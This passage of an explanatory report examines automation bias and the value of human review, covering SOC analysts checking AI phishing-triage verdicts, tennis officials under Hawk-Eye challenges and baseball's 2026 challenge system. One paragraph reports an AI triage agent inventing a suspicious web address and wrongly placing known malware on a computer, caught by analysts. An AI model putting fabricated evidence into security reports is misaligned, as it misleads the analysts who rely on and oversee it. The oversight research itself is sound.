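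share recovered = (1 − agent's recall) × share of the agent's missed attacks that reviewers catch

Bono set the agent's recall, the share of attacks it flags, at 80 per cent in the trial, which he says is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large random samples. The agent therefore missed 20 per cent of attacks, and reviewers who saw its wrong benign verdicts still caught 54 per cent of them. At those rates, reviewers would recover about 11 per cent of all attacks (0.20 × 0.54), which is not negligible.

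Whether it is worthwhile depends on the base rate. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, close to the rate in Microsoft's sample. The agent correctly flags 96 malicious emails and mistakenly flags 24 harmless ones. It labels the other 880 benign, including 24 that are malicious. The table compares three policies for those 880 emails, using the trial's error rates. Under all three, analysts check the 120 flagged emails with the agent's verdict showing.

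| Policy for emails the AI calls benign | Emails that analysts read | Attacks caught, out of 120 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close them automatically | 120 | 84 | 13 |
| Review them with the verdict showing | 1,000 | 97 | 133 |
| Review them with the verdict hidden | 1,000 | 104 | 313 |

Reviewing the emails with the verdict showing catches 13 more attacks, but analysts have to read 880 more emails and raise 120 more false alarms. Hiding the verdict catches another seven attacks but adds 180 false alarms, about 26 for each extra attack. If reading time is the same either way, hiding the verdict is better only if a missed attack is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. This may well be true of an email designed to steal an administrator's password, but not of one that advertises fake watches.

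The last row holds only if analysts who can't see the verdict would behave like the Control group, who judged a mixed queue in which a fifth of the emails were malicious. Analysts who received only the emails that the agent had called benign would soon notice that nearly all were harmless, and might become just as lenient as if they had seen the verdict. A SOC would have to mix these emails with others to prevent this. The Control group also called 35 per cent of harmless emails malicious. The scoring scheme may have encouraged this, so there could be fewer false alarms in practice.

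Automatic closing looks best when analysts are short of time. If they can read only 120 of the 1,000 emails, they catch about 84 attacks by reading those the agent flags and about 12 by choosing at random. Bono estimates that analysts who read only the flagged emails find 3.1 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group when a fifth of emails are malicious and the agent makes the planted mistakes. The trial's headline figure of 6.5 times assumes the lower share of malicious emails in Microsoft's sample and an agent that makes no mistakes. In both cases, about 83 per cent of the gain comes from skipping the emails with benign verdicts, and the rest from seeing the verdicts and explanations.

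The trial doesn't establish Bono's further claim that these gains involve no loss of protection. At 80 per cent recall, analysts who read only flagged emails would find 70 per cent of attacks, while the Control group found 79 per cent. After adjustment for experience, the estimated difference was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.497). But the trial was designed to test whether recall would stay within about 3 points of the rate for analysts without AI, and an estimate of 4 points with this much uncertainty doesn't show that it would.

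The case for automatic closing gets stronger as the agent improves. If its recall rose to 95 per cent, the same reviewers would recover fewer than 3 per cent of all attacks. At 100 per cent, they could only add false alarms. But a SOC needs to know its agent's recall to make this judgement, and if nobody examines the closed emails, the SOC may not find out when attackers learn to get past the agent.

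A SOC can automate some benign verdicts and have analysts check others. *Humans and Automation* (2024), a review of research on SOCs, recommends more automation for well-understood, less severe threats and human oversight where the process is ambiguous. For instance, software might close reports about familiar newsletters while a person checks any email that asks for a payment.

### Six analysts and 108 tickets

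The Microsoft trial used real emails, but the analysts weren't protecting anyone. Banstola and colleagues studied analysts at the university who were doing real security work. The researchers built an AI agent called the Companion, which looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't close a ticket or change anything on the network. The analyst can edit or ignore the draft, or ask for more evidence.

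In the study, six analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused all or part of its text on 98 tickets (91 per cent), kept its verdict on 72 (67 per cent) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69 per cent). Their changes depended on what the Companion had concluded.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst's verdict: benign | Uncertain | Malicious | Recommendation removed |
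|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts never removed a recommendation from a benign finding because those findings recommended no action, so the lack of removals is not evidence of the deference seen in the Microsoft trial. The verdicts are more informative. Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them towards benign, and accepted all 38 benign verdicts.

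The analysts were therefore correcting what they saw as false alarms, and they never reported an attack that the Companion had called benign. Perhaps there were no such attacks, since real intrusions are rare. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study doesn't show whether the analysts agreed with the Companion after careful review or because of automation bias.

Many of the corrections relied on local knowledge. In 15 of the 26 tickets that analysts changed from uncertain to benign, the same rule had flagged a Cloudflare service that makes a computer reachable from the internet. The Companion treated each case as unusual, but the analysts knew that students at the university often set up such connections on their own devices.

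Analysts also caught some clear errors. In one case, the alert's background notes linked to a known piece of malware, and the Companion wrote as though that malware were on the computer under investigation. In another, it invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst discovered by asking where the address came from. Banstola and colleagues take this second case as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

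Use of the Companion rose sharply after the researchers made its claims easier to check. At first, it reported its search results as text written by a language model, which could make things up. Analysts were reluctant to rely on these reports, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. On 28 May the researchers added screenshots of the pages the searches had returned, which separate software captured from the original sources.

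Analysts used the Companion for 1.4 per cent of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9 per cent in the last four. After screenshots were added to its drafts, analysts kept at least some of them in 95 of 105 reports. The screenshots probably helped increase use, since analysts already put similar images in their own reports, but analysts were also becoming familiar with the tool, and the researchers improved the layout of its drafts in July. Only three tickets came before the screenshots, too few to usefully compare how much text analysts reused before and after.

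A screenshot lets an analyst confirm what a search returned without repeating it, but it doesn't show whether the Companion skipped a search it should have run. This matters most for benign verdicts, which may be wrong because evidence is missing. Easier checking may also encourage analysts to stop working independently. By the last two weeks, one of the heaviest users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

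The tickets aren't a representative sample of the SOC's work. Analysts chose when to use the Companion and may have avoided alerts they expected it to handle badly. Managers gave access only to more experienced staff, and three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers also changed the tool during the study and worked alongside the people they were observing. Analysts knew that the tool was experimental and that they were responsible for any mistake, so they may have been more careful than they would be with a product their employer had approved.

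### What surveys, interviews and simulations add

Thurner and colleagues interviewed SOC staff from 17 organisations, including managers and engineers as well as analysts. Participants rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks of using language models, mainly because it could let attacks through. A few admitted that they didn't always check an AI's output. One manager said people might find that the tool works, skip one review because that is easier, and then "skip it again and again". Participants also named time pressure, tiredness and lack of expertise as causes of over-reliance.

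The interviewers supplied the list of five risks, so the ratings don't show that everyone would have raised over-reliance unprompted. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they can't establish how often analysts accept wrong verdicts or whether time pressure causes them to.

Most participants wanted language models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. The Microsoft trial gives this preference some support, because analysts missed many more attacks after wrong benign verdicts, while wrong malicious verdicts had no clear effect. But a model that flags more harmless activity also gives analysts more alerts to check. If they check each one less carefully as a result, some of the benefit is lost.

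*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024) reviewed 48 articles on SOC automation and what it means for analysts. It recommends telling analysts how reliable a tool has been over time and the confidence level of each recommendation. The advice is sensible, but following it doesn't necessarily make people check more. Microsoft's analysts knew that 95 per cent of benign verdicts were correct, which was a good reason to accept them. The review is useful for its account of the risks and possible remedies, but not as a measure of how common automation bias is.

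The largest survey, Tilbury and Flowerday's *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), asked 720 analysts about their preferences for two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred to have either people or software do the whole job, and showed little interest in sharing it. This suggests that analysts might resist reviewing an AI's verdicts all day, though the survey did not measure how well they would do it.

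Nath and colleagues analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The posts mostly described the models as helping a person decide, and rarely as handling an incident from start to finish. The researchers couldn't verify the posters' jobs. AI use has also spread faster than rules about it. According to a vendor's summary of a survey by the training organisation SANS (2026), 79 per cent of SOCs use AI tools but only 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow.

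*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared two focus groups, with 21 master's students in total, on security tasks. Only one group had access to language models, and it was usually more accurate. On one harmless email, 88 per cent of its answers were correct, against 18 per cent in the other group. The AI group did worse on some hard questions, such as which attacks a company can withstand by keeping spare systems.

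Among the students who worked with AI, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about recovering from stress also did better on the tasks. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that less resilient people may rely on AI too much. But each group had only about ten people, who weren't working analysts, and the researchers didn't plant wrong advice to see who followed it. The correlation could equally reflect differences in skill or in experience with language models.

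The way software presents its advice appears to affect how accurately people classify security alerts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students in simulated alert triage. Participants classified 65 per cent of alerts correctly when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71 per cent when they saw a short written reason, 78 per cent when they saw what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 82 per cent when they saw the confidence level with an optional written reason. They read the written reasons quickly, and the less experienced sometimes accepted them uncritically.

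Each participant saw only four alerts with each kind of explanation, and none worked without AI, so the experiment can't measure automation bias directly. Rajhans also works for a security vendor, Palo Alto Networks. Still, the results suggest that a convincing paragraph of explanation can be a poor safeguard. The planted benign verdicts in the Microsoft trial came with such explanations, so the explanations, and not only the verdicts, may have caused some of the missed attacks.

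Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report that early experience with an AI tends to have a lasting effect on how people treat its advice. Participants who saw it succeed at the start of a simulated shift later accepted its advice almost automatically, while those who saw it fail kept checking even after it improved. Participants were also more likely to accept advice in assertive language. But the paper also states that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same AI behaviour, so it is unclear how only some of them could have seen early errors. Because of this inconsistency, and because not all the participants were analysts, the study is weak evidence about security operations centres.

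### The missing measurements under time pressure

Hardly any of this research measures decisions in a working SOC, and none of it isolates the effect of time pressure there. Moosmann and colleagues searched for studies related to how analysts explain their decisions about alarms. Of the 55 papers they found with user studies, only seven included field exercises, and only 14 clearly limited their participants to SOC professionals. Their search terms didn't target automation bias, so the search may have missed relevant work, but experiments on practising analysts are scarce.

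The Microsoft trial rewarded speed in all three groups, so it can't show whether analysts would have caught more of the incorrect benign verdicts with more time. At the university, researchers recorded how long tickets stayed open, but those times included periods when the analyst was handling another alert or had gone home, so the researchers couldn't use them to compare busy shifts with quiet ones.

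Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. The experiment would also need groups with plenty of time, to isolate the effect of the pressure. It would be difficult to run in a live security operations center, because marking a real attack as benign could let the attacker continue. Researchers could instead plant harmless simulated attacks among the day's alerts and compare how many the analysts miss when the queue is short and when it is long.

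## Tennis officials before and after a machine could reverse their calls

At many professional tennis tournaments, cameras record where every ball lands, so researchers can check both disputed and undisputed calls. They don't need to plant mistakes, as they would when studying security analysts. The roles are also reversed, since in tennis the machine can overrule the person.

### How a challenge works

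In the mid-2000s, up to ten officials ran a big match. A chair umpire oversaw everything, and about nine line judges each watched particular lines and called the ball in or out when it landed nearby. The chair umpire could overrule a line judge, but players on hard and grass courts had no way to appeal.

That changed in March 2006 at a tournament in Key Biscayne, Florida. Players could challenge a call, and Hawk-Eye would reconstruct the ball's path from six to ten linked cameras. A large screen then showed the players, officials and spectators where the ball had landed. If Hawk-Eye confirmed the call, the player lost one of the two or three challenges allowed in each set. If it contradicted the call, its result replaced the call and the player kept the challenge. Players very rarely ran out of challenges, so officials almost always knew that a player could contest their next call.

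Hawk-Eye's makers report an average error of 3.6 mm, on a ball 67 mm wide. Professional tennis treats its measurements as correct, and so do Almog and colleagues, who used its records to compare officials' calls with and without review.

### Why a wrong "out" is harder to undo

Suppose a player hits the ball just past the baseline and the line judge wrongly lets play continue. Her opponent challenges, the screen shows that the ball was out, and the opponent wins the point. A correct call would have ended the rally in the same place. (If the ball was a first serve, the server gets a second one, as after any other fault.)

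Suppose the ball lands just inside the baseline and the line judge wrongly calls it out. The call stops play, and the rally can't resume from where it stopped even if the screen shows that the ball was in. The chair umpire has to decide whether the call prevented the opponent from returning the ball. If the opponent had a real chance of reaching it, they replay the point. If not, the player who hit the ball wins the point.

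Either ruling can cause an argument. A player who had hit an almost certain winner may have to replay the point, while a player who thinks she would have reached the ball may lose it. Officials who want to avoid these arguments therefore have a reason to call a doubtful ball in, since the on-screen review decides the point if they are wrong.

### Reconstructing what the officials called

Hawk-Eye was already recording matches at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so researchers can measure officials' errors by the same standard in both periods. Human decisions are rarely this easy to check. If a judge refuses bail, for example, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court, and the judge may have known something that the records leave out. A line judge, by contrast, has hardly any private information that could justify calling an "in" ball out.

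Almog and colleagues studied 698 men's singles matches from 35 tournament editions (an edition is one year's staging of a tournament). Only seven editions, with 109 matches, took place before machine review was introduced. The latest version of the study is dated 4 November 2026. Earlier drafts, beginning with *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), give some further details.

The matches contain about 474,000 bounces, most of them easy to judge. Before review was introduced, officials got 0.6 per cent of all bounces wrong, but 13.9 per cent of those within 100 mm of a line and 32.9 per cent of those within 20 mm. Of the 3,316 bounces within 20 mm, 556 came from matches without review.

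Hawk-Eye's records don't include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred mistakes from what happened next. If a player hit the ball out but won the point, or if at least three more strokes followed the ball that landed out, the officials must have treated it as in. If every stroke landed in and the last player to hit the ball lost the point, they must have called that last shot out. A second serve after a first serve that landed in also suggested a wrong "out" call. For matches with review, the researchers used records of challenges to restore the original calls, and matched 2,038 of 2,108 challenges to a particular ball.

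They tested these rules against video of 43 matches. Depending on the rule, 86 to 98 per cent of the points it flagged were genuine mistakes. They left out clay courts, where the ball leaves a mark that players could already ask the chair umpire to inspect.

### More "in" calls near the line

With review in place, officials' rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm out, while their rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm in. Both estimates adjust for the ball's distance from the line, its speed, the score and the type of match.

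The rise is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052 in a test that repeatedly resamples the data), and the fall could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). But both changes are consistent with officials becoming more likely to call doubtful balls in.

Before review, officials called close balls out too often. According to an earlier draft, they called in 42.8 per cent of balls landing within 20 mm of the line, although about 52 per cent were in. Together with the error rate of 32.9 per cent, these figures imply that officials wrongly called out about 40 per cent of the balls that were just in, and wrongly called in about 25 per cent of those that were just out. Adding the estimated changes under review makes the two rates almost equal, at about 36 and 34 per cent.

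Officials' earlier tendency to make more wrong "out" calls than wrong "in" calls may have come from eyesight. Almog and colleagues cite a 2008 study of Wimbledon officials by Whitney and colleagues that found the same pattern. People tend to see a moving object slightly further along its path than it is, so a ball that lands just inside the line can appear to land outside it.

With review in place, the officials changed which mistake they were more willing to risk, but their closest calls didn't become more accurate overall. About half of the balls within 20 mm of the line were out, so a rise of 8.6 points in the error rate on one side of the line and a fall of 4.1 on the other would add about two points to the total error rate.

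An earlier draft gives another reason to think that the officials' decision threshold changed, rather than their ability to see the ball. It plots how often officials called a ball "in" at each distance from the line. If officials had become worse at telling in from out, the curve would have flattened near the line, but it was about equally steep in both periods.

### After a reversal in the same match

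Tournaments with and without review might differ for reasons unrelated to review, so Almog and colleagues also looked at how officials' calls changed within a match after a public reversal. The officials became more likely to call later close balls in after a wrong "out" was reversed, and more likely to call them out after a wrong "in" was reversed.

The officials reacted more strongly to a wrong "out" than to a wrong "in", as you would expect if a wrong "out" was the mistake they most wanted to avoid repeating. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the seven tournaments played before machine review began.

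However, the data don't show which official made each call. The next close ball may have landed near a different line judge, who had only watched a colleague's mistake on the screen, or the chair umpire may have started intervening more readily. The results therefore describe how a crew reacts, but can't show how one person changes after a machine overrules them.

Performance reviews probably don't explain the reaction. Tennis authorities did not include Hawk-Eye results in officials' evaluations for the first couple of years.

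### Fast serves and slower shots

Serves in these matches averaged about 150 km/h and other shots about 83 km/h. At 150 km/h, a ball travels its own width in less than two thousandths of a second. An official can take a moment to think before making the call, but can't look at the bounce again. Being more careful helps only if the official is watching the right place when the ball lands.

The table shows how total errors changed with review, in percentage points. The figures for the separate distance bands come from earlier drafts.

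| Distance from the line | Serves | Other shots |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm | +7.3 | −3.1 |
| 20 to 100 mm | −1.7 | −2.0 |
| All balls within 100 mm | about 0 | −2.3 |

On the closest serves, the error rate rose from about 32 to about 39 per cent. The rate for all serves within 100 mm of the line barely changed, because about four in five of them landed more than 20 mm away, and a small improvement on these easier calls offset a larger deterioration on the hardest ones. For the closest of the other shots, the error rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, but this change was not statistically significant.

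The researchers argue that officials knew when a serve was coming and roughly where it would land, so they were already concentrating and had little more attention to give. During a rally, the ball may come near a particular line at any moment or not at all, so an official's mind can wander, and watching more closely can improve their calls. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, called these "really different attentional problems for referees" in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024).

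The threat of a reversal can change how officials call balls they are unsure about, even when trying harder doesn't help them see any better. On the closest serves, this seems to have increased wrong "in" calls by more than it reduced wrong "out" calls.

Speed is only part of the difference, though. Before review was introduced, officials misjudged about 14 per cent of both serves and other shots that landed within 100 mm of the line. An earlier draft also compared the slowest quarter of serves, which averaged 133 km/h, with the fastest quarter of other shots, which averaged 106 km/h. Officials got only 11.6 per cent of those serves wrong, compared with 15.6 per cent of the other shots, because knowing where to look more than made up for having less time.

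The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of time pressure, and the improvement on slower shots is also uncertain. In the latest version, the fall of 2.3 points has a standard error of 1.2 and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Still, the results suggest that reviewing fast decisions may help most when people have some attention to spare.

### What the study claimed in 2024

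*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, first released in January 2024 and revised in February, reported that tennis officials lowered their overall mistake rate after machine review began. Kellogg Insight reported the fall as 8 per cent, based on an estimated drop of 1.1 percentage points from 13.6 per cent for balls landing within 100 mm of the line.

The November 2026 version has the same estimate, with a standard error of 0.8, but describes it as not statistically significant. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5. The researchers now conclude only that they found no evidence that officials became less accurate. The result still helps address the worry that people will stop trying once a machine can correct them, because the interval makes a large effect of that kind unlikely.

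The latest version also includes less about psychology. The 2024 paper used a model of rational inattention to estimate how much officials dislike being overruled. Rational inattention is an economic theory in which attention takes effort, and people give a decision only as much attention as it is worth to them.

The model gives an official a payoff of 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong call that nobody challenges. If a challenge exposes a wrong call, the payoff is 1 + *c*, where the 1 is for the corrected result and *c* is the penalty for being overruled. An official with a *c* of 0 would be as content as if the original call had been right. At −1, a reversed mistake feels as bad as an unchallenged one, and below −1 it feels worse.

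Attention has a price, *k*, for each unit of uncertainty that it removes. The model measures uncertainty with the formula that Claude Shannon devised for information theory. If the official chooses the best amount of attention, then for balls that were in:

*s* / *k* = ln(*P* / *Q*)

Here *s* is the stake, or how much better off the official is for calling such a ball correctly. *P* is the share of balls called in that really were in, and *Q* is the share of balls called out that really were in. When the stake is bigger or attention takes less effort, the official's calls become more informative, so *P* and *Q* move further apart.

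The latest version's counts for balls within 100 mm show how the estimate works. Before review, *P* was 0.892 and *Q* was 0.172, so the logarithm of their ratio was 1.64. The stake was 1 by definition, so *k* was about 0.61. With review, *P* was 0.883 and *Q* was 0.134, so the logarithm was 1.89. If *k* was still 0.61, the stake must have risen to about 1.15, meaning the officials behaved as though a wrong "out" had become 15 per cent worse. By the same calculation for balls that were out, they behaved as though a wrong "in" had become about 2 per cent less bad.

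To estimate how much worse a reversed call is than an unnoticed mistake, we also need to know how often reversals happened, because only reversed calls carry the extra penalty. One draft put the observed challenge rate for wrong "out" calls at 45 per cent, which would make a reversed call about 33 per cent worse than an unnoticed one. In the latest counts, however, review corrected only 22 per cent of wrong "out" calls, which would make each reversal about 68 per cent worse.

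The published estimates also changed between versions. According to the February 2024 abstract, officials cared twice as much about wrong "out" calls under review. In a later draft, the increase was 37 per cent. The November 2026 version still reports the shift towards "in" calls but no longer quantifies the psychological cost.

Leaving it out seems right, because *c* in the model combines everything that made officials avoid wrong "out" calls, including embarrassment, an angry player and the extra ruling about whether to replay the point. An official who felt no shame but hated arguments could produce the same numbers.

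### Could something else explain the shift?

Tournaments were not randomly assigned to use review, so other differences between the two groups could have affected the results. Ball locations and speeds were similarly distributed in both groups. A leading official who had helped introduce Hawk-Eye told the researchers that umpires' training, assessment and selection had not changed substantially, nor had line judges' positions or instructions. The official also said nobody had told umpires to call more close balls in.

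A stricter comparison used only events that the researchers observed both with and without review, such as the Miami tournament. The shift between the two kinds of mistake remained fairly large, but p rose to 0.152, so this comparison alone can't rule out chance.

The shift may also have built up over time. In 22 of the 28 editions with review, officials called a larger share of the closest balls "in" than the average for editions without it. An earlier draft estimated that this share rose by a further 0.45 percentage points each month after review began (p = 0.11). The researchers suggested that officials were gradually adapting. But a drift towards "in" for some other reason would look much the same, and the seven earlier editions give only weak evidence of whether a trend already existed.

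The same draft found a clearer shift in the early rounds than from the quarter-finals onwards. Tournaments give their best officials the later matches, so less skilled officials may have reacted more. But only 40 of the 109 matches without review were in the later rounds, and a weaker result in a smaller group doesn't show that the groups really differ. The draft found no similar difference between more and less prestigious tournaments, which makes the importance of the match a less likely explanation.

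Officials already faced some scrutiny before 2006, because television commentators could use Hawk-Eye replays to criticise their calls. The study therefore measures the effect of adding challenges and immediate reversals in the stadium. It might have found a larger effect if officials had started with no camera review at all.

The study also can't separate the effect of review by a machine from the effect of any review. Players on these courts had no right to challenge calls until Hawk-Eye was introduced to decide the challenges. Officials might have shifted their calls in the same way if a person with a slow-motion replay had been overruling them. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with tournaments that had human review but otherwise similar rules.

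### What review is worth

Almog and colleagues show that if officials change their calls once a review system arrives, an organiser can misjudge whether it is worth the price by estimating how many past mistakes it would have corrected. The table uses the study's counts for every 100 balls within 100 mm of a line.

| | Wrong "in" | Wrong "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.9 |
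| Officials' first calls with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes left after challenges | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.0 |

Challenges corrected about 34 per cent of wrong "in" calls and 22 per cent of wrong "out" calls, so most mistakes stood even with review. Still, the share of close calls that ended up wrong fell by about a third, which supports Martin's remark to Kellogg Insight that final decisions were "way better".

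An organiser who expected officials to carry on as before would apply those correction rates to the first row and expect review to avoid (5.61 × 0.34) + (8.28 × 0.22), or about 3.7, mistakes per 100 close calls. The actual difference between the first and last rows is about 4.9. If avoiding a mistake is worth £100, the organiser should be willing to pay about £486 per 100 close calls, 32 per cent more than £368. A match had about 24 such calls, so review led to roughly one fewer wrong result per match.

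This assumes that the two mistakes are equally harmful. The next table shows the harm avoided per 100 close calls when one mistake is worse than the other, counting the less serious mistake as one unit of harm.

| Relative harm | If officials had not changed | With the change in their calls |
|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equal | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Wrong "in" 4 times as bad | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Wrong "in" 10 times as bad | 20.7 | 18.4 |
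| Wrong "out" 10 times as bad | 19.7 | 35.1 |

Once a machine could reverse their calls, officials made fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls. This reaction makes review more valuable if wrong "out" calls are the main concern. If a wrong "in" is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out", the reaction makes review less valuable than the simple calculation predicts, even though fewer mistakes remain in total. It is hard to see why a wrong "in" would be that much worse in tennis, but in medicine or security one kind of mistake is often far worse than the other.

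Correcting a mistake can also do harm. Suppose each reversed wrong "out" does half a unit of harm through the interrupted rally and the argument that follows. If the two kinds of mistake are otherwise equally harmful, the benefit is 2.8 units if officials don't change their habits and 4.2 if they do, because they then make fewer of the calls that are awkward to reverse.

The 32 per cent is more an illustration than a reliable forecast, because these sums use raw counts and the fall in officials' own mistakes was not statistically significant. The method would be useful to any organisation that can first run a trial to measure how its own staff respond.

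### Wimbledon without line judges

Most big tennis events have since replaced algorithmic review with automated line calling. By July 2025 every event on the men's ATP Tour used it, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025). Wimbledon let players challenge calls from 2007 to 2024, then replaced its line judges in 2025 with a Hawk-Eye system that makes the calls itself. Armstrong (2025) reported that about 80 of the 300 judges stayed on as court assistants with no say in the calls.

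On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed long. No call came because the people operating the system had mistakenly switched it off on part of one side of the court, the Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported.

The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play, made a phone call and ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova couldn't ask for a review because Wimbledon had also scrapped that procedure (Associated Press, 2025). Kartal then won the game, and Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth, "You took the game away from me." Pavlyuchenkova later won the match.

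Helwerth had the authority to call the ball out himself. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he thought it was out. *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, assumed he felt he hadn't seen it properly. An umpire who no longer expects to make such calls may not watch the line closely enough to make one when the system fails. Automated calling also makes a failure hard to notice. The system announces only balls that are out, so when it was off on this occasion, its silence suggested that the ball was in.

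The system was off for three points before anyone noticed. Bolton blamed "human error" and said that two other officials, one responsible for reviews and the other for Hawk-Eye, should have told Helwerth about the problem. Three people could therefore have caught the failure, but none did in time.

In the commentary Armstrong posted for City St George's, University of London, the management professor Feng Li argued that the new arrangement was brittle because it offered no immediate remedy when something broke. Li also argued that combinations of people and technology rarely work well because they blur responsibilities. The years of Hawk-Eye review are a counterexample, since officials and the machine together left fewer wrong calls than officials alone, and everyone knew who had the final say.

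The club responded by making it impossible for operators to switch off ball tracking manually, and said that the error "cannot now be repeated", according to eNCA's *Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder*. This prevents one kind of failure, but in June 2026 a fault in the line-calling system stopped play on every court at Wimbledon's qualifying tournament, the second disruption that week, according to Reuters' Arabic-language story *عطل تقني يوقف تصفيات ويمبلدون* (2026).

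## Baseball umpires after a reversal

In baseball, a single umpire behind home plate rules on every pitch the batter doesn't swing at, about 150 in a game, whereas a crew of officials shares the line calls in a tennis match. Researchers can therefore compare the same umpire's calls before and after the machine overrules one of them.

### The 2026 challenge rules

Batters can challenge a called strike, and catchers and pitchers can challenge a called ball, by tapping their helmet or cap. They have two seconds to decide and can't take advice from the dugout, according to KTVU's *Robot umpires coming to MLB in 2026 under new challenge system*. Twelve Hawk-Eye cameras track every pitch, and the scoreboard shows where the disputed pitch went. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the strike zone. Major League Baseball says the process takes about 15 seconds.

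Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the machine upholds the umpire's call. A team that begins an extra inning with none left gets one for that inning, according to ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026). Players therefore sometimes let a wrong call stand to save a challenge for later, or because they aren't sure it was wrong. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first inning in which Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took a called third strike with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but Marte didn't challenge the call, even though his team still had both challenges, and the inning ended.

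South Korea's system is fully automated, so players cannot choose whether to challenge a call. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 league survey in which 47 per cent of American fans preferred challenges, 30 per cent preferred human umpires and 23 per cent wanted full automation.

### Where the boundary lies and how sharp it is

Lee and colleagues analysed 4,114,256 ball and strike calls from 2015 to 24 August 2026, along with 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season. The machine reversed 4,525 of the challenged calls, or 53.6 per cent. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports a rate of 54 per cent for the full season.

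Umpires almost never call a strike on a pitch far outside the zone and almost always do on a pitch well inside it. Near the edge, the chance of a strike call rises along an S-shaped curve. The umpire's boundary is the point where that chance reaches 50 per cent. Its sharpness is how quickly the chance rises on either side. Lee and colleagues adapted a model from Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, which in its simplest form is:

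chance of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* + *a*) / *w*))

Here *x* is how many inches the pitch is inside the edge (negative if it is outside), *a* is how far outside the edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and *w* is the width of the region where the call is in doubt. A smaller *w* means a sharper boundary. The table gives the chance of a strike call for three invented umpires.

| Umpire | Pitch 1 inch outside | Pitch 1 inch inside |
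|---|---|---|
| Boundary half an inch too wide (*a* = 0.5, *w* = 1) | 38% | 82% |
| Boundary in the right place (*a* = 0, *w* = 1) | 27% | 73% |
| Boundary in the right place and twice as sharp (*a* = 0, *w* = 0.5) | 12% | 88% |

Moving the boundary inward only trades wrong strikes for wrong balls. In signal detection terms, *a* reflects the decision threshold and *w* reflects sensitivity.

The strike zone's boundary and its sharpness had both been changing for years, so Lee and colleagues projected the trends from 2015 to 2025 forward one season and compared the result with umpires' calls in 2026. The boundary had moved inward more than predicted, most of all at the bottom of the zone and on the side away from the batter. Only the top edge stayed within its predicted range. Sharpness was close to its forecast at every edge.

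From 2015 to 2025, umpires wrongly called strikes on 41.9 per cent of fastballs just outside the edge of the strike zone, compared with 25.0 per cent in 2026. They wrongly called balls on about 15 per cent of fastballs just inside the edge in both periods. For changeups, slower pitches meant to deceive the batter, the share of wrongly called balls rose from 13.3 to 18.1 per cent.

### A new strike zone in the same season

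These figures use the 2026 zone for every season, although umpires were not trying to apply it in 2015. The traditional rulebook zone is a three-dimensional space above home plate whose top and bottom depend on the batter's stance. According to Baseball Savant, the automated zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height. A curveball that clips the front of the old zone but drops too low by the middle of the plate used to be a strike and is now a ball.

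MLB (2026) told fans before the season to expect a slightly smaller strike zone. Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, calls the change "a formal redefinition of what a strike is" in *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026). FanGraphs (2026) compared pitches thrown up to 25 April in 2025 and 2026. According to Fox News (2026), the comparison showed that the zone umpires called had shrunk at the top and sides. Early in the 2026 season, 9.6 per cent of batters walked to first base after four balls, up from 8.4 per cent in 2025.

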